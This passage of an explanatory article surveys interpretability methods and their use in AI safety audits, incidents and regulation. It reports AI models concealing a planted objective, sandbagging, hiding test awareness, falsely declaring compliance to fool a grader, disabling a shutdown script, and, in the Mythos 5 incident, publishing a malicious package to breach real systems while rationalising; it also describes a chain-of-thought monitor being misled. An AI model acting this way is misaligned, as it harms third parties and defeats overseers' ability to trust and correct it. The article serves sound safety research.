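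Training can correct the reconstructor's errors directly, because the correct activation is known. The verbaliser has no correct description to imitate, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that the reconstructor can turn back into the correct activation.

Starting this process from plain copies of the model did not work, because a language model has not been trained on activations in place of words and produces nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore first trained both halves on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be thinking about at the end of a passage of text. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. The verbaliser keeps the style of the summaries, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce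 unknown biases.

### Why a good copy can come from a false description

The loss rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not the text is true. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, using ordinary words with meanings that only the reconstructor could use. This is a real risk, because in some early runs without the summaries the text became garbled while the score went up. The verbaliser could also copy out the passage the model had been reading so that the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it. Verbalisers do quote the passage in places, but their limit of fewer than 500 tokens is too short to reproduce the long contexts used in training.

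False details can help the reconstructor too. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. The detail was false, but it still pointed to the right country and subject.

To look for a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled the order of their points. Any of these changes should have disrupted a code that depended on exact wording or order. The score fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. They found little evidence of a code, although they think enough further training would probably produce one.

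The researchers looked for invented content by running the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the checkable claims in the descriptions and compared each with the text, making occasional mistakes. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved. A rising reconstruction score therefore does not mean that the descriptions are becoming more truthful.

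Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and reran the reconstructor. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to test a single claim this way.

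All these tests concern what the model had been reading, so anyone can check the results against the text. A safety auditor is more interested in a claim such as "the model suspects a trap", but there is no text to check that claim against. The verbaliser is itself a language model and may be good at guessing. If an activation shows only that a user is angry, the verbaliser might add a plausible reaction that the activation does not contain.

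Researchers can test some of these claims by changing the model's activations. Anthropic had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the verbaliser described a rhyme about a rabbit, though the model had not yet written anything. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

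When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly ended on "mouse" or "house". But steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were broken. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely without altering any plan.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (background instructions) indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced many more odd numbers than steering in a random direction, which is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile,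 and the researchers could not reproduce the original setup through Anthropic's public interface.

Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

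### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs much less computation, because reading an activation takes little more than multiplying it by one matrix. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

At the last layer this is easy, since the model itself converts the activation into a score for every token. At an earlier layer, the answer depends on what the remaining layers will do. A Jacobian is a grid that records how much each number in the final activation changes when someone slightly changes each number in the earlier one. The researchers computed Jacobians for a thousand texts and averaged them:

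J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t is the position of the token whose activation changes and t′ is the same position or any later one. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

The function "norm" rescales the numbers, U turns them into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

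Averaging separates what an activation generally leads the model to say from its effect in one text. For instance, a representation of a spider might make the model say "8" in answer to a question about legs, but across many unrelated texts it will more often make the model say "spider". An older technique, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the last steps directly. It gives similar results in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones.

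Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the model's activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance.

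### A global workspace

The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to global workspace theory, from neuroscience. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and outside awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read. The paper contrasts adjusting one's posture without noticing with deliberately planning to go shopping.

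Gurnee and colleagues use the term for a set of functions. They looked for representations that a model can report, call to mind when told to, reason with and pass to many different operations, while routine processing continues without them. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. To test these functions, they mostly swapped one word's direction in the activations for another's and left the rest unchanged.

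| Function | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a choice | The sport the model had thought of, from soccer to rugby | It reported rugby. In tests like this, the new item reached the top five answers 88% of the time |
| Reasoning in two steps | The unspoken animal, from spider to ant | The answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts |
| Supplying many operations | One concept for another in various questions, such as France for China | 76 of 192 answers changed as expected, and 101 with a swap of double strength |
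| Routine processing | The language of a Spanish passage, from Spanish to French | The model called it French and named Victor Hugo as an author, but continued the passage in Spanish |

Swapping these directions might work only because it changes some representation of a spider, in which case changing any other representation of it might work just as well. To check this, the researchers built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split the probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part while holding the concept's J-space directions at their original values, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect had evidently passed through the J-space too.

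Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the number, by about 17% of the model's layers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words that the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It could still solve many maths problems if it wrote out the steps, but did much worse when it had to answer at once. This supports the view that a model can use written reasoning to do work that it would otherwise have to do internally.

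More than half of the 192 swaps failed at normal strength. Swaps failed most often for concepts that had barely registered in the lens, especially number words. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in directions that do not match the words "two" or "seven".

### Disputes over the workspace

In the theory, the brain's workspace depends on loops that send signals back to earlier stages and on separate processors that compete for entry. A transformer has no such loops while it computes a single token, and it has no obviously separate processors. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both differences.

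The researchers looked for a counterpart to "ignition", the sudden commitment to one interpretation that is supposed to mark entry into the brain's workspace. They fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled close to one country or the other. The lens also begins to give readable results at about that depth. The researchers do not know whether the resemblance to the brain goes further.

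Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces several experts the company invited to respond. Two, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response. Their commentary therefore draws on close knowledge of the work, but it cannot replace an independent replication.

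Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The lens's omissions matter more for safety. It lists single tokens, so the concept "prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. The list also doesn't show how the words relate, so if it contained "user", "model" and "lie", nobody could tell from it who was lying to whom. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, including almost all of those from the first third of the layers.

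The swap from Spanish to French raises a more serious problem. Claude kept writing Spanish whatever the J-space contained, because it can write Spanish without using the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues accept that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way, and they cannot predict which tasks will bypass it.

### What the methods can establish about one answer

Each method could give an investigator a different part of the explanation for why a model answered "8" to the question about the animal that spins webs.

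| Method | What it could establish | What it would leave open | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Which features, starting from which words in the prompt, led to "8" | Why attention went where it did, and what caused the transcoder's errors | Change a feature in the original model and compare the effect with the graph |
| Natural language autoencoder | A readable suggestion that the model had a spider in mind at a given token | Whether the activation really contained this, and whether the answer depended on it | Look for the same claim at nearby tokens, then edit the text and steer |
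| Jacobian lens | That the activation disposed the model to say "spider" | How the model arrived at "spider", and anything it did outside the J-space | Swap "spider" for "ant" and see whether the answer becomes "6" |

A natural language autoencoder's descriptions are the easiest to read and the least certain, so they are best used for ideas to test by other means. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty tool and reported its own answer to a sum, the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

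A successful intervention shows that the answer depended on what the researchers changed, at least on that prompt, but other parts of the computation may also have contributed. An investigator who finds no sign of deception in a graph, a description or a list of words cannot rule it out, because each method misses part of what the model computes.

The size of the missing part is also a poor guide to its importance. Natural language autoencoders leave 20–40% of the variance in activations unexplained. In the two-step questions, the J-space part of a concept held only 10–15% of the variance but had most of the effect on the answer. A motive that an auditor needed to find could account for an equally small share.

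## What interpretability has contributed to safety audits

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or tendencies its developer does not want. Interpretability methods show only part of what a model computes, and audits are one way to test whether that part is useful for safety. Researchers have used these methods on models with a planted flaw, on commercial models before release, and on models that had attacked real companies. Simpler methods could often have found much the same things, and outsiders can rarely check the internal evidence, because most of these models are closed.

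### A planted objective

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) by planting an objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and having other researchers look for it. Amodei used this exercise as evidence for interpretability.

The researchers first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. In the fictional study, researchers had found 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Some biases were trivial, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Others were harmful, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. The model also began to act on biases left out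 of this second stage, so it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models as well as the particular habits.

Four teams, who knew nothing about the objective or the training, then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

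The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure does not show which mattered more. Later work suggests it was the data. In an automated version of the exercise, AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the Oxford documents and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the successful autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, an auditor with the training data could have used an ordinary search engine instead.

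The planted flaw was also unusually easy to look up because the training data contained a written description of it. There may be no such description when a model accidentally learns to cheat, as OpenAI's agents apparently did before they attacked Hugging Face.

The format has spread to other problems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies it to models that deliberately underperform on tests.

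### Agents as auditors

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same flawed model to test natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. An AI agent carried out the whole audit by questioning the model, inspecting its internals, and forming and testing hypotheses. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original exercise. They gave it different combinations of tools, including a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and a search of the training data.

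To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew its biases were a documented flaw of reward models, not just notice that the model favored chocolate.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data, something the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the answer, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. They revealed features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

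However, the autoencoder made no difference when agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training. Searching for "reward model" turned up the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents did better with the first-stage documents alone than with all the data, because when they had all the data they tended to assume the problem came from the later stages and searched there.

The test favoured the natural language autoencoder in two ways. First, the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained autoencoders on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the output mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence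 from the model's internals. This seems reasonable, since such evidence can be as good as evidence from a document, but it mainly helps agents that have tools for reading internals.

The autoencoder did not help agents find significantly more odd behaviours. They used it mainly to explain behaviour they had already noticed by talking to the model. Outsiders can try the method on flaws they plant in open-weight models, but they would need Anthropic's help to repeat this audit.

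### Recognising a test without saying so

Auditors of commercial models have used interpretability mostly to deal with evaluation awareness. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the case as its leading example of practical work on a model's internals.

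Rereading the test results would not have revealed those failures, though more realistic tests might have. The tool was simple, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions for concepts, did no better than ordinary steering. Steering can also disturb a model in unintended ways, so the 8% may not reflect how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested with what its activations suggested, across seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and translated the activations into text. A language model then graded each description for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, and one sign was enough to flag the transcript. Another grader checked the model's own words for suspicion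 that it was being tested.

The internal measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, which tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined to do so without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

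Flagging a transcript because of one description in 50 could easily produce false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. To check, the researchers applied the measure to 50 transcripts of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, so the grader seems to make few such mistakes. But with only 50 transcripts, the true flagging rate for ordinary work could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation on which the measure flags 6% of transcripts may not differ from ordinary work.

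The measure also misses some awareness, and on the blackmail test it detected less than the model stated outright. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands. But even tokens right next to a stated suspicion often had descriptions with no trace of it, and the researchers do not yet know why.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have. The measure was higher on evaluations than in real use. On six evaluations, it rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

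The rewriting experiment is better evidence than the steering experiment, in which the researchers put "this is a test" into the activations and then read the same activations. Steering therefore mainly confirmed that the autoencoder can recognise that idea when it is present. The researchers do not claim that a score of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The scores also do not show whether Opus 4.6 behaved differently because it recognised a test.

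An auditor could look for unstated awareness with fewer resources by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, or by training a linear probe. The researchers object that a model questioned afterwards can work out an answer it had not considered before, and that a deceptive model might lie. Neither objection applies to a probe, and the researchers accept that probes might also work.

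### Odd behaviour before release

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model's Russian answer did not seem to come from the user's mention of vodka. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian.

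This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found foreign-language prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. Anyone at Anthropic can check this by looking at the data, so the finding does not depend on trusting the autoencoder. A direct search for English prompts with foreign answers, a fairly natural check, would also have found the fault, but the researchers knew where to look because of the descriptions.

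During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that run a stored series of commands. It used one anyway, added a line to its script declaring that it had not, and wrote nothing about why. In the model's audit, the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations suggested a motive, referring to the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

Anyone who read the script could see that the declaration was false. The autoencoder also suggested that the model meant it for a grader, which is the hardest part to confirm. The verbaliser might simply have inferred from the false declaration that it was there to fool somebody. The experiment with odd and even numbers provides some support, since editing a description from "reward" to "penalty" changed Opus 4.6's answers, but it involved a different model and a much simpler task.

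In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model to be the best-aligned it had released so far, but noted that the model sometimes took "concerning actions" to get around obstacles.

### Investigating real attacks

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic said that no model had deliberately tried to escape its test environment. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

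A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also faulted the models for motivated reasoning and for a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic published the detailed investigation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also covered a fourth incident the company had since discovered.

The investigators were most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it soon found that it did. A document in the exercise mentioned that somebody at the target company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and, after a long struggle to register an account, published it on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users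 install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic tested in several ways whether the model really believed it was in a simulation.

| Method | What the investigators compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence out of context | How often the model took the output of its tools as a sign of a real system | 79% when it saw each output alone, about 1% during the attack |
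| Follow-up questions | How often it admitted possible harm | 13% normally, 27% when told that the answer was private |
| Edited transcripts | What changed when they added evidence that the internet was real, just before it committed to the plan | It wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about as often as before |
| Template lens | How often activations resembled those that come before words such as "probably" | 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, 8.2% in similar sentences |
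| Natural language autoencoder | How often a description indicated a real environment while the model wrote that it was simulated | 44 of 234 actions |

Most of the case against Mythos 5 comes from the evidence presented out of context, the follow-up questions and the edited transcripts. All of these require running the model, but not looking inside it. They show that the model could recognise a real system and that awareness of possible harm did little to stop it. When the investigators added a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route.

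Another experiment suggests the model kept going partly because it had already started. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

The internal evidence is weaker. The difference in the template lens is small, and the autoencoder can invent details and may use "real" loosely, as when it described a "real" payment page. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The investigators trusted the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

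They also looked for signs that the models were rationalising. For 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly gave descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions might only summarise the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that would let it continue.

The same problem affects the findings about an internal research model that had broken into the systems of companies unrelated to its task. When investigators asked the model whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 replies, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway. The autoencoder showed reliable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the replies in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison may mean little, because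 if the second group was only the 15 replies left over from the 225, there would be about a 48% chance of finding none even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It also withdrew its July explanation, saying it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

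Critics had rejected that explanation from the start. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi argued that the important failure was in alignment, because Claude should have realised that it was in the real world. He thought rationalisation was probably why it hadn't. He based this view on the published account, without access to the model's activations. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's later post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected to a letter in which Anthropic had told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

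Internal evidence could matter more for monitoring than it did for this investigation. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads chains of thought after the event. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations might be less prone to this error. But the company's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The safeguards on its released models would also have blocked all three of the original attacks.

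Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's account. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read what the model wrote and did. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from before and after the incidents. To verify the internal evidence, however, outsiders would need to run the interpretability tools on the models' activations.

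The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had meanwhile seen similar behaviour. In 9 of its 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This time the internet connection was deliberate, so a misconfiguration could not explain these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report on the institute's website.

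### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would start from a safety problem and use whatever method solved it, including methods that don't use the model's internals.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to make their reconstructions more accurate. It came to think this work had taught it little, because nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be for a given purpose. It learned more from proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. On one of these, detecting harmful prompts, plain probes beat sparse autoencoders. The team also recommends the search for a planted objective as a proxy task, because it directly tests whether researchers can understand a model.

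One of the team's own investigations did not need interpretability. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's chain of thought and found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

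The team does not claim that reverse engineering is useless. It accepts that the most important insights may come from research with no immediate application, but its members disagree about how much of that research the field should do.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had previously aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

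The two teams had different reasons. Google DeepMind's team was largely disappointed with what its earlier programme had achieved. Lindsey says the need is growing because models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to understand the models' reasoning at the time. He also worries that written reasoning will become less informative, and cites the findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

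Lindsey cites Anthropic's investigations of its own incidents as examples of work that now needs interpretability. In the September investigation, though, investigators based their conclusions mainly on written reasoning, follow-up questions and edited transcripts. The need for interpretability is therefore clearer for future models that write down less of their reasoning, although investigators could still edit transcripts to see whether those models act differently.

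## What a requirement of interpretability could demand

A law or company policy that required foundation models to be interpretable could mean several things, some much harder to satisfy than others.

| Demand | What would satisfy it | Can developers meet it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose documentation | Facts about the training data, design, tests and intended uses | Yes |
| Explain single decisions to the people affected | An account of why this applicant did not get the loan | Partly. They can describe the model's role and how its answer depends on the input, but usually not the computation |
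| Show internal evidence against named dangers | Findings from the model's activations, for example about unstated evaluation awareness | Yes as supporting evidence, no as proof that a danger is absent |
| Explain the computation as a whole | A description that predicts what the model will do on any input | No |

Documentation requires no understanding of the model, so low scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index mostly reflect what companies choose to publish.

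Explaining a single decision is harder. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The bank can tell a rejected applicant that the model recommended rejection and an employee followed the recommendation. It can also rerun her application with a higher income or a different postcode, and tell her which changes would have changed the recommendation. Anyone with access to the model can check these statements. But they do not describe how the model combined the income and the postcode. Circuit tracing would recover only part of that process, and only on some prompts.

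Evidence from a model's internals is most useful when a developer has reason to doubt its own tests. In 2024, Anthropic described a hypothetical case in which a developer cannot rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe, or that the model could deliberately underperform on tests and undermine monitoring. Good test results would then prove little. The developer could add evidence from a probe of the model's activations, though a clean result would not be conclusive either.

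Nobody can explain the whole computation of a large language model. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from that goal.

### What existing laws and policies require

The EU AI Act, its code of practice, and the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI mostly require documentation, behavioural tests and safeguards. None of them makes evidence from a model's internals a condition for releasing it.

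Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which include most foundation models. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation covers what developers designed the model to optimise for, which is different from the algorithm it learned.

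Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. This includes systems built on a foundation model. The article mainly calls for instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight, so a developer could probably comply without knowing how the underlying model computes its answers.

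Article 86 comes closest to requiring explanations of single decisions. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank could probably give such an explanation without examining the model's activations. Article 86 covers only certain high-risk systems. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, the right to an explanation may have little practical effect.

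Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code calls for risk assessments and up-to-date evaluations, and suggests methods such as question sets, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers can include interpretability, but can also rely on behavioural tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the AI Act and California's law on frontier models. Its risk processes apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around oversight.

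Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks. The third version, from February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Anthropic can use interpretability findings in the reports. But thezvi lists a complaint from Nathan Calvin that this version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. A lack of internal evidence would therefore not oblige Anthropic to stop.

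On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety cases it wants developers to prepare before they continue reinforcement learning on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

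OpenAI's guidelines call for training that discourages misbehaviour, isolated environments and live monitoring. Developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. The automated graders used in training should not see a model's chain of thought, so that the model does not learn to write reasoning just because it scores well. 卜 adds in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that a colleague must write a dissent looking for flaws in the safety case, and that each senior reviewer can veto the training run.

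After a serious incident, researchers should look for its cause by removing or resampling parts of the process and comparing the results. They could, for example, retrain a model without certain tasks, so even here the evidence need not come from activations. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers the list far better than current practice, but he doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about the habit of listing known risks one by one.

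OpenAI uses evidence from inside the model in one of its monitoring rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine a model's activations at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The rule does not require an explanation of the model before training can continue.

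The White House Accord, which six US companies signed in September 2026, is less specific. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments: internal controls, a team to oversee them, an external assessment and a board committee to receive the reports. A company could fulfil all four without doing any interpretability research.

### A research programme instead of a rule

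The US government is paying for research into the kind of evidence that a stricter rule would need. In June 2026, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched AI Forge, a programme that gives university researchers access to powerful models and the computing resources to study them. Interpretability was one of its three original areas. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's main guide, calls for methods that establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress, so that people can test the claims. It also says that current methods do not scale.

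The guide uses "interpretability" broadly. One of its five research challenges is to find what caused a failure after a long sequence of interactions, without access to the model's internals. Another is to explain why an agent took a whole series of actions, which may depend on its memory and tools as well as the model. A law that used the term this way could count a good record of an agent's actions as interpretability. The programme's website, run by GovSignals, now divides the interpretability work into predicting failures as they emerge and finding what caused them.

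### Why a threshold is hard to set

By November 2026, the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted common limits on AI development that depended on safety. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that one would require companies to meet a set of safety thresholds before advancing their models further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone".

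Pachocki suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own test data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki gave no such scale for how well people understand models, only an example of a possible milestone, "a successor to CoT monitors", which are monitors that read chains of thought. He also did not specify the first capability limit, according to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026).

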